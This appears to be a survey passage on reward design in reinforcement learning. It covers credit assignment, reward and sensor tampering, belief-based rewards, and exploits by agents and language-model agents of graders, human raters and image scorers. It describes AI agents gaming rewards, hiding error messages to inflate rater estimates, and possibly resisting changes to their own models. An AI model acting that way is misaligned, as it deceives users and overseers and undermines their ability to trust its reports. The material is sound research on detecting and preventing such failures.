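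Replaying requires an extra simulated step per agent and isn't possible with a real fire or on a real road. A common alternative, COMA, trains a critic to predict the team's return for every action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction over all its actions, weighted by how likely it is to choose each. In Moghaddasi's tests, agents trained on this credit did no better than agents trained on the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's return well, but the credit calculated from their predictions for single actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

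Both can be true because credit is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose chance changes the return by 10 in a typical episode and an agent's choice changes it by 0.1. A critic with a typical error of 1 would predict returns very well, but its error would be ten times the credit it is meant to measure.

Castellini and colleagues instead have a network learn the immediate team reward, which is easier to predict than the whole return. The network still needs the full state and every agent's action, but only during training. Both methods also depend on what they compare the agent's action with. For agents with continuous actions, such as accelerations, *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) takes the comparison action from the agent's past experience.

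### Estimates from local information

Colby and colleagues tried to avoid using the full state. After each step, the system broadcasts the team's score to every agent. Each agent learns to predict that score from its own state and action alone, then subtracts its prediction for a fixed default state and action from the score it received. This needs no more information than learning from the shared score.

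The estimate of the difference reward was tested on simulated rovers that observe points of interest and sense nearby points and other rovers only as totals for each of four directions. Ten rovers using the estimate performed 88% as well as with the exact difference reward and 23% better than with the shared score. With 100 rovers, the figures were 79% and 49%. In a simpler task, where 1,000 agents each chose one of ten nights to visit a bar, agents using the estimate took longer to learn but ended up performing nearly as well as with the exact reward.

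With the estimate, what is good for the agent is no longer guaranteed to be good for the team. When Colby and colleagues sampled a million random situations, the learned prediction pointed in the same direction as the team score in 94% of them with 10 rovers and in 78% with 100. The subtracted number also depends only on the agent's own default, so it can't reflect what the other agents did at that moment or cancel their noise the way the exact difference does.

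Messages between agents can supply some of the missing information. In *Surrogate Difference Evaluations with Limited Peer to Peer Communications*, King, Forer and colleagues (2018) report 95% performance with 0.04% of the communication volume.

Another approach relies on the way an agent's influence often takes time to spread and weakens with distance. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, simulated a task where agents spread out over an area, and found that agents that sensed their two nearest neighbours did about as well as those that sensed eight. They attribute this to the team's reward in such tasks being roughly a sum of local rewards, each of which depends mainly on what happens nearby.

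*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) applies the same idea to assigning credit. The method starts with a separate reward for each agent, such as each car's own travel time, and a graph of which agents can affect which others at the next step. An agent learns from its own rewards immediately, but from another agent's rewards only once its action could have affected that agent. If a car brakes, it can affect the car behind it after one step and the next car after two. Braking can't have caused those cars' earlier rewards, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the average update.

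In tests with known and learned graphs, the method matched or outperformed strong methods that used only local or only shared rewards. Le and Ta also proved a bound on how much experience an agent needs, which shrinks when influence spreads slowly. For 20 cars in a line with γ at 0.9, where each driver reacts only to the car ahead, this bound is about 3.3 times smaller than the bound for ordinary learning from the shared score. If drivers also react to the car behind, influence spreads in both directions and the bound is only about 1.8 times smaller.

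## Agents that can alter what the reward reads

The car that stopped on the ramp raised its score without making any reading less accurate. An agent that can change what its sensors report can also raise its score by altering those readings while leaving the rest of the environment as it is.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studied this option on a small grid with a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. At each step it receives a reward of 1 for every diamond it sees in the goal area.

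Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and a second special tile adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like small pictures stuck to a camera lens. The view has room for four fakes, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

### One real diamond or four fake ones

The intended policy is for the agent to take one step up, walk right until it has pushed the diamond into the goal area, and stop there. The agent then sees one diamond and receives a reward of 1 per step.

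The tampering policy visits the special tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then walks to the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie in that area, it collects a reward of 4 per step, although the real diamond hasn't moved.

Suppose the intended policy starts collecting after 3 steps and the tampering policy after 12. Tampering is then worth 4γ⁹ times as much as the intended policy, or about 2.5 times as much with γ at 0.95. The intended policy is better only if γ is below about 0.86. A larger reward per diamond doesn't help, unlike a larger arrival bonus on the small grid, because it raises the value of the fakes by the same factor.

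Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering in terms of the link between the facts that matter for the task and the reward's input. The designer expects this link to vary within some range, as when a camera shows different tiles because the agent turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the link outside that range, as a self-driving car would if it used a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The definition refers to the facts that matter for the task because a camera with a picture stuck to its lens still shows what is in front of it, but no longer shows where the diamonds are.

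An agent can exploit a badly written reward, as the touch robot did at the rear wall, without changing this link. A more careful rule or an extra sensor can fix such a reward. An extra sensor helps against tampering only if the agent can't alter that sensor too.

Everitt and colleagues treat a third problem separately, in which the agent changes the program that computes the reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current program, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. This doesn't help with fake diamonds, because the current program also rewards them.

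### Shared and separate sensors

Ring and Orseau described the same problem more abstractly in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent and can run any program the agent chooses on the incoming observations. An agent that maximises reward can have the box report the highest reward, 1, at every step.

Suppose the agent gives probability p to the box being real and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

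p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure the box exists before using it, and if r̄ is 0.9, about 91% sure. The threshold is below certainty whenever honest work earns less than the maximum reward, so an agent that keeps gathering evidence about the box will eventually use it.

This agent receives its reward separately from its other observations, so it can fake the reward and still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it with an agent whose goal is defined by the observations themselves. They argue that the second agent would use the box too, even though it would have to replace its observations and could then no longer see the world. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because a faked observation teaches it nothing about the environment.

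The diamond agent navigates using the same camera that determines its reward, so each fake diamond hides a tile the agent might need to see. According to Everitt and colleagues, this need for information weakens the incentive to tamper. If the reward came from a ceiling camera instead, the agent could stick a picture over that lens and still find its way around. Outside sensors that resolve aliasing can therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper.

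Sharing a sensor protects the reward only while the agent still needs to see. Once the diamond agent has reached the goal area, it has nothing left to look for, so four fake diamonds do not hinder it.

### The argument about environmental goals

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online reference work, makes a more general argument. Suppose a designer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent has a video camera, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. The argument has four premises:

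1. Training changes the agent according to what its inputs report, including the reward signal.
2. The designer wants a fact in the world, a real apricot on the plate.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can produce the same inputs without producing the fact.
4. Some of these other ways are easier.

If all four premises are true, training for more reward will eventually favour a way of getting it that is easier than placing a real apricot. The agent could make an imitation that fools the person, take control of the button, change what signal a press sends, or take over the reward channel directly. The first two premises cause no trouble on their own, because as long as a real apricot is the only way to get the reward, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to place apricots.

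This is one reason the rewards in earlier cases worked as well as they did. The glider in the thermal could raise its measured lift only by flying into better air, and the Khepera could change its proximity readings only by moving.

Arbital proposes a toy problem. In the first phase of training, the designer restricts the agent's actions so that the reward is 1 exactly when the apricot is there. The designer then loosens the restrictions, and some of the new actions produce the reward more easily without an apricot. The agent can't tell from the first phase's data whether the designer wanted the apricot or the reward, because the two always occurred together. Arbital expects an agent trained by standard methods to switch to the easier actions, but notes that nobody had tested this.

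### Does the agent want the reward?

One objection is that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. Trial-and-error learning reinforces only what an agent has tried, so an agent that has never faked an apricot has never been reinforced for doing so. Its policy may not represent the reward at all. Everitt and colleagues identify what would increase an agent's reward, but they don't claim to predict what a particular training run will produce.

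This offers more protection when tampering is harder to discover by chance. A diamond agent that wanders at random will soon step on the special tile and see its reward rise. Taking over a reward channel might require a long series of steps that bring no reward until the last one, so trial and error could miss it. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world could find those steps without trying them first.

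The post *Reward button alignment* predicts that such a planning agent would come to want people to press the button if it has experienced a few presses, sees each one just before the reward arrives, and has no other strong rewards. Telling the agent about the button wouldn't be enough. If the designer hid the presses, the agent would instead come to value whatever it was doing when the reward arrived, such as sending a good email.

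A commenter doubts even the first prediction, because people addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it, and an agent might likewise end up with a distorted version of the goal. The author replies that people have many competing drives, which a designer could remove from the agent beforehand. Neither offers an experiment.

The objection weakens the claim that a trained agent will pursue reward. But it doesn't show that the agent will pursue apricots, as the designer wants, because many goals fit the training data equally well and the agent could learn any of them.

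Another objection is that weak agents can't do any of this. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues agreed that reinforcement learning agents mostly weren't capable of serious tampering, though they mentioned as a possible exception the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". The third premise is explicitly about capable agents, so this objection limits when the argument applies but doesn't refute it. *Reward button alignment* similarly expects useful work from such an agent only until it can manipulate the person or seize the button.

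A third objection is to the distinction between goals about sensors and goals about the world. *Locality of goals* contrasts the goal of making a sensor read 23 with the goal of keeping a room at 23 °C. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank without any change to its workings, so its goal is hardly about heat. A thermostat with a camera, a position sensor and the ability to reason about them would fit far fewer environments, and its goal would more plausibly be about this room. A commenter replies that even this agent can check only its inputs, internal state and outputs, so no goal is purely about the environment.

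The commenter is right about what an agent can check, but those three together contain much more information than the latest reading. An agent that has visited the special tile four times has a different history from one that has pushed a diamond, even if both now see diamonds. Two proposed remedies use this difference.

### Paying according to the history

Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the whole history can always prevent this kind of tampering if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Because the history contains every action, the reward can be designed to stop the first time the agent deviates from that policy. On the diamond grid, the agent would be rewarded only for going one step up, then right, and then stopping. If it visited the special tile, it would get no further reward, however many diamonds it saw afterwards.

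This proves that a suitable reward exists, but the proof has little practical use, because a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly instead of training the agent. A useful reward would indicate whether the diamond is in the goal area, and the agent would find its own way of getting it there.

The reward averaged over the possibilities consistent with the history would discount diamonds that appeared because the agent visited the special tile, since its model includes the effect of those visits. But the designer would have to supply a model that covers every way of altering the camera, including ones nobody has thought of.

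### Paying according to a belief

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the agent itself first learn a model of the environment from its actions and observations, including how its actions affect its sensors. The reward would then depend on the environment's state according to this model, averaged over the states that remain possible.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment holds a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and redraws it at random every fourth step. The agent earns 1 for correctly predicting the bit's next value. It normally sees the current value, but it can overwrite this reading with any value. If the reward compared the prediction with the reading, the agent could make them match and earn 1 every time. Hibbard's reward instead compares the prediction with the model's estimate of the bit itself. An agent that leaves its reading alone is right on three steps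 out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its reading loses track of the bit and averages 0.5.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two such examples and no general proof. In both, the agent benefits from looking because the environment is partly random. Hibbard notes that if the environment were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model would have no further need to look.

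There is also a general reason why faking evidence doesn't pay, which holds even when information has no further use. Let D mean that the diamond is in the goal area, let a be an action, and let o be the reading that follows it. If the model is correct, the agent's expected belief in D after the reading is

Σₒ P(o | a) P(D | o, a) = Σₒ P(D, o | a) = P(D | a)

So the expected future belief equals the probability of D given the action alone. Pushing the diamond towards the goal area raises this probability, but sticking a picture on the lens leaves it unchanged.

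For example, suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.3, and the camera shows a diamond 90% of the time if one is there and 10% of the time if not. The agent will see a diamond with probability 0.34. If it sees one, its belief in D rises to 0.79, and if it doesn't, its belief falls to 0.05. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each, is still 0.3. With a picture of a diamond over the lens, the agent is certain to see a diamond, but it knows the picture is the cause, so its belief stays at 0.3.

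If the reward is proportional to the belief, the average reward is therefore the same for looking as for faking, and only moving the diamond raises it. This doesn't hold for rewards of other shapes. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its belief is at least 0.25. Its belief of 0.3 is already high enough, and an honest look would keep it above the threshold only 34% of the time, so the agent would do better to cover the lens. If the threshold were 0.75, the agent would do better to look, because only an honest look gives it a chance of reaching the threshold.

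*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the principle with a fridge. A person's estimate of whether there is milk inside should change when they see milk, but not when they decide to look. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

### When the model is wrong or the reward misreads it

The guarantee fails if the agent's model doesn't account for the picture. Suppose the agent has covered the lens, but its model still treats the camera as 90% accurate and each reading as fresh evidence. The first reading that shows a diamond raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.79, the second to 0.97 and the third to over 0.99. The reward rises with the belief, although the diamond hasn't moved.

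An agent that planned with the same faulty model wouldn't foresee this gain, since the model predicts an average belief of 0.3 for any action that leaves the diamond in place. An agent would discover the gain if it learned by trial and error, or if it predicted its readings with one model and interpreted them with another.

Everitt and Hutter give an example of this last kind. A chess-playing agent is unsure what its designer wants. It gives probability 2/3 to a goal under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a goal under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent learns about the goal from its rewards, which it assumes are genuine, but it can predict that a tampered sensor will always report 1. If it loses on purpose with the sensor fixed at 1, it concludes that the designer wanted it to lose. Its belief in the second goal rises from 1/3 to 1, so it values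 the loss at 1 instead of −1/3.

An agent with a correct model would never expect such a rise in advance, so Everitt and Hutter use the principle as a check. Their agent may take an action only if its prediction of the reward it will see matches the prediction implied by its beliefs about the goal. Fixing the sensor at 1 is ruled out because the agent would be certain of seeing a 1, while its beliefs give that a probability of only 1/3. They proved that an agent restricted in this way gains nothing by faking evidence. The proof covers a single action and assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. How to guarantee that agreement remained an open question.

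*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) answers the worry about wrong models by arguing that they would cause simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a more urgent problem than self-delusion. This is reasonable for a model that is wrong about many things, but a model could be accurate about everything except one way of covering the lens. An agent in training is especially likely to find that error because it raises the reward.

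Even a correct belief can produce a wrong reward, because the reward program has to read the belief from the agent's memory and can misread it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, two models are both 90% confident of the same fact, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the first format into the second, the program will reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. An agent that anticipates this when planning may have a reason to resist changes to its own model. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that avoids this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use.

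Even if the agent's memory has a stable format, the reward program may misread unusual beliefs, and the agent could earn reward by coming to hold them. The designer would again have a badly written reward, now one that reads the agent's memory. The memory must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamond only if later observations can reveal it. On the grid they can, because the agent can clear the fakes from its view.

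### Pointing at the cause behind the data

Basing the reward on the state of the world isn't enough either, because the sensors are part of the world. "The camera shows a diamond" is also a fact about the state, and Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent whose goal is to make it true would tamper with the camera. The designer has to choose the right fact to reward from everything the model contains.

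Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers using examples to teach an agent the task of building bridges. The simplest way is to train a classifier on camera images of bridges being built and of other things. The agent can fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge building in front of the camera. The designer can add such videos to the negative examples, but can't list every trick in advance, and the agent may keep learning after the classifier is fixed.

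A second way is to let the agent learn a model of the physical world and to train the classifier on the model's states. A new trick should then fail because no bridge appears in the model. But people labelled the training examples, so the classifier might learn "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" instead of "bridge-building". On those examples, this wrong rule is always at least as accurate as the intended one. If the labellers got 2 of 100 examples wrong, the intended rule would match 98 labels and the wrong rule all 100. More examples can't correct this, because the wrong rule fits whatever labels they receive.

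Demski's third suggestion is to have people judge the rules themselves. For instance, they could label imaginary scenes in which someone builds a bridge with nobody there to label it, since the two rules give different answers in that case. Demski is unsure exactly how this should work. It would also require explaining the agent's model in terms that people understand, which is also hard.

Arbital describes a more direct approach, training the agent not to tamper. The designer repeatedly gives the agent new actions that make the reward easier to fake, and at first a second signal marks each fake. Later the designer switches that signal off and checks whether the agent still avoids new kinds of fakes while using its new abilities to place apricots. In a remark on the article, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this easier to try but less likely to solve the underlying problem. The agent might learn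 only to avoid tampering itself, and might stop pursuing apricots if someone else tampered with the button.

### Language-model agents and their graders

Language-model agents that run commands and edit files often run alongside the program that grades them, so they have more opportunities to influence the result than a robot with a camera. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as processing data and making programs faster. Every task had an honest solution, and the benchmark records separately whether the agent solved the task and whether it exploited the grading. Thaman contrasts it with *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks can't be passed honestly, and *EvilGenie*, which focuses on detecting exploits.

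The models exploited the grading in 0% to 13.9% of runs. These figures include taking advantage of weak checks and other shortcuts as well as tampering with what the grader measures, so the rate of tampering alone is lower. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Models exploited tasks more often when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made versions of the tasks that offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many actions to solve honestly, and all 13 models exploited these longer versions more often. The highest rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The two models that had never exploited the standard tasks exploited the longer versions in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, although increases that small could be due to chance. The overall pattern fits the fourth premise of the apricot argument, since what matters is how easy the alternative is compared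 with the real task.

Training seems to matter too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, refined with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was refined mainly with examples to imitate, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The tests don't show whether these models pursue reward as a goal. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the runs with exploits included an explicit justification, often presenting the shortcut as an efficient way to do the job. A model pursuing a high score might write such a justification, but so might one that had picked up a habit in training.

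Restricting access to files, checking intermediate steps and protecting the grader reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. These measures make exploits harder, whatever the agent's goals. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless graders improve too. Everitt and colleagues similarly doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward would still work against much more capable agents.

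## Human raters and cameras that see only part of the scene

In 2017, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts on a screen. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. This was not tampering, since the hand did not alter the camera or the raters' answers. The aliasing was in the raters' view rather than the agent's, because a real grasp and a hand in front of the object produced the same picture.

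OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports the case and the method behind it. The method suits tasks that people can judge but can't easily write a formula for. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to these choices, the agent trains on that function, and the program selects further pairs for the person to compare where its predictions are least certain. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in that training, so the fitted function scored most of what it did.

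OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mistake to the raters having only one viewpoint. A second camera to the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

### A learned reward without information about the food

Methods of this kind usually assume that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

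1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the return of the clip under the person's own reward function. If A's return is higher by 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time. The program looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when that function lacks a fact that the choices depend on. In one simulated task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The true reward depends on how much food reaches the mouth, how much lands on the floor, the spoon's distance from the mouth, and the force on the patient. To make the clips, Tien and colleagues took a trained policy and replaced some fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They computed the preferences from the true reward, so the preferences contained no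 human error. They then trained a neural network on these preferences to learn a reward function, and used that function to train a new policy for a million steps.

| Reward used to train the policy | Food included in the observations? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | Yes | 97.3% |
| Learned from preferences | No | 4.0% |
| True reward | No | 99.0% |

The learned reward lacked the food information, so it gave a full spoon and an empty one in the same position the same score. The policy trained on it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. In the training clips, a spoon near the mouth usually went with a good result, so distance helped to predict the preferences. The network also gave weight to a joint angle and two parts of the robot's command that have no effect on the true reward.

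The policy in the last row had no information about the food either, but the simulator computed its reward from the full state, so every spill lowered the reward. Spilling depends on how the arm moves the spoon, which the agent senses, so it could learn which movements to avoid.

A learned reward can fail even when the observations are complete. In another experiment on the same task, with the food included and 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 60.3% of the time. In nearly all the training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and it kept rewarding the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

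### Two ways to please a rater with a limited view

In the feeding task, the preferences depended on the food, but the learned reward could not. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the reverse case, in which the agent and the reward function have the full state but the rater sees only part of it. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that includes OpenAI's method and that developers also use to train chatbots.

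The rater sees some observations, forms a belief about which episodes could have produced them, and estimates the episode's return as the average under that belief. Let G be the true return and G_obs the rater's estimate. If the state fully determines the observations, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. It then selects the policy with the highest average estimate, J_obs, which may not be the policy with the highest average true return, J.

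An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

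The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an intent to deceive. Overjustification is less obviously bad, since the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They proved that when RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that

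J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J. Its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must therefore be larger than the best policy's, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

G_obs has the same form as a reward averaged over a belief, and such a reward is safe to optimise when the belief's probabilities are correct. But a rater's belief may start out reasonable and become wrong as training changes the policy. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows the current policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

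### Hiding an error message

Their main example is a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs the drivers. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed CUDA installation is worth −5. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r) because the user dislikes having errors hidden.

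An attempt to install CUDA succeeds with probability p. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. The rater assigns probability h to the second case. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors were suppressed.

| Choice after installing the drivers | True return | Rater's estimate |
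|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + h(5 + r)) |

Suppose p and h are both 0.5 and r is 1. The true returns are 1 for stopping, 3.5 for installing openly and 3 for hiding errors. The rater's estimates are −2, 3.5 and 4.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the return by 1.5 on average.

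Hiding has a higher estimate than logging whenever

h < 5/(5 + r)

When r is 1, the limit is about 0.83, so even a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would teach the assistant to conceal failures. The rater values the silent log at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8, which is higher than the total of −4 for a visible failure after the drivers. The limit is lower for a user who minds hidden errors more. When r is 5, the rater only has to be more than 50% sure of a hidden failure to avoid teaching the assistant to hide failures.

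If p is below 1/3, the best choice is to stop without attempting the installation. But if the assistant tries it and hides any error, a failure leaves the same log as stopping, so the rater gives the same estimate. If the installation succeeds, the estimate is 11. As long as there is any chance of success, the rater's average estimate is therefore higher for hiding than for stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)). Ordinary RLHF never selects stopping, however suspicious the rater is.

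More suspicion only leads the assistant to learn a different mistake. With p at 0.1, r at 1 and h at 0.9, the estimates are −4.4 for stopping, −2.5 for installing openly and −2.86 for hiding. The assistant therefore installs openly, for a true return of −2.5, although stopping has a true return of 1. This is overjustification, because the assistant attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten to show that it isn't hiding anything.

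In a second example, the assistant installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library worth another 5. A failed NumPy installation subtracts 1. The normal log shows nothing about NumPy when it installs successfully. A detailed log reports the success, but having to read it subtracts 1 for the user. With a success probability of 0.5, the best choice is to install NumPy with the normal log, but RLHF never selects it. If a rater who sees nothing about NumPy in the log puts the probability that it installed successfully above 0.3, the assistant stops after Python and gets credit for NumPy anyway. If the rater puts that probability below 0.3, the assistant installs NumPy with the detailed log, which the user doesn't want.

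Lang and colleagues also trained policies on choices from a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the policies' behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results also matched the formula, except in four settings.

### What feedback can reveal when the learner knows the rater's view

Even if the learning program knows what the rater sees and believes, and takes this into account, it can learn from the rater's choices only the return averaged over the rater's beliefs. Two return functions fit all possible choices equally well if and only if their difference, apart from a constant, comes from some reward on states and averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity.

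The CUDA example has a harmful ambiguity. A successful installation is worth 10 with or without error suppression, and both produce the same log. Suppose the rater who sees this log thinks each is equally likely. A reward function that gives 0 for success with errors logged and 20 for success with errors suppressed also averages 10, so it fits the rater's choices equally well, and further comparisons can't rule it out. With p at 0.5 and r at 1, hiding errors would return 8 under this wrong reward, and logging them would return −1.5.

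The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the rater can't tell a silent installation from stopping after Python, because other comparisons supply the missing value. Trying to install NumPy without Python produces a visible error, and comparing that with doing nothing shows that an error subtracts 1. Installing Python and then getting a visible error is worth 0, so installing Python and stopping must be worth 1. If the rater values the silent log at 3.5 and thinks its two explanations are equally likely, the program learns that the silent installation is worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

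In four tests with a simulated rater, a program that modelled the rater's view found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The program failed in one CUDA setting, where it still learned to hide errors. It succeeded in the other CUDA setting, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the ambiguity remained.

The program used the rater's exact beliefs, which a designer would have to estimate. Lang and colleagues proved that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. But they doubt that people form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, and suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

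*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler precaution, which is to give the reward model only what the rater saw during each evaluation. This applies when the reward model can't interpret those observations any better than the rater can. If the model receives the full record in training while the rater sees only the log, it learns from the rater's approval that hidden errors are acceptable. If it also receives only the log, it learns that errors are bad, and it might then apply this to a full record in which the errors appear. The paper presents this generalisation as a theoretical possibility.

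Raters could also get more information before they give feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest letting them question the agent about facts that affect the reward, but didn't measure the effect. The agent's answers would help only if people could extract what its model contains and translate it into terms they understand, which remains difficult. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same kind of failure arises when raters are uncertain about what will happen later. It proposes simulating the consequences and asking for feedback in hindsight.

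### Adding cameras

Many robot researchers now replace the human rater with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which scores how well camera images match a written instruction. Like a human rater, it can score the same scene differently from different angles. *RMTL* (2026) shows one moment of a manipulation task from six cameras, and the scores differ substantially. The method uses their average as the reward, which fluctuates less during an episode than the score from any single camera.

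Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MVR* that videos of simulated humanoid robots often scored higher when filmed from the front, because the limbs were easier to see, even when the movement was no better. Their method films episodes from four sides and trains a function of the robot's state to rank pairs of videos as the scorer does. The videos in a pair may come from different sides, and a second training term reduces viewpoint-specific effects. The trained function then scores every step without images, but it needs the simulator's state.

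Averaging the estimates from several cameras gives weight to a camera that can't see the relevant object. Suppose a cube is 90% of the way to its target. If the estimate is 0.9 from a camera with a clear view and 0.4 from a camera blocked by the robot's arm, the average is 0.65. A model that takes both images as input could rely on the clear one.

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, compared these options by adapting Robometer, a pretrained model that scores videos of robots, to estimate progress from 0 to 1. They paired a camera whose position varied with a fixed one. The average errors for familiar camera directions were:

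| Simulated task | One camera | Two cameras, estimates averaged | Two cameras, read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Push a cube | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Stack a cube | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Insert a peg | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

Averaging in the second camera barely helped on two tasks and slightly increased the error for stacking, where a cube behind another can appear to be on top of it. Averaging helped most when the first camera was badly placed. For pushing viewed from far outside the usual directions, averaging reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.111, and processing the images together reduced it to 0.043.

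Across all the simulated tasks and camera groups, the joint model had 41% to 69% less error than averaging. On real tasks with a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, the reduction was about 21%. The joint model also received each camera's position and direction, which the other models did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the images together. These errors were measured on recorded attempts, so a policy trained against the scorer might still find positions that look misleading from both cameras.

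### Policies that exploit an image-based scorer

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with a policy that receives a vision-language model's score at every step. In the paper's main simulated experiments, the policy receives the score only at the end of an episode. Episodes also run to their full length, because stopping early on success would signal success to the policy.

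Scoring only the outcome doesn't help if the scorer mistakes one outcome for another. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of success from eight video frames as the reward. They checked the results against the simulator's record of which drawers had moved. Before training, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed at the task but pulled a partly open upper drawer further out. Training changed these rates by the following percentage points:

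| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another image-based scorer | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

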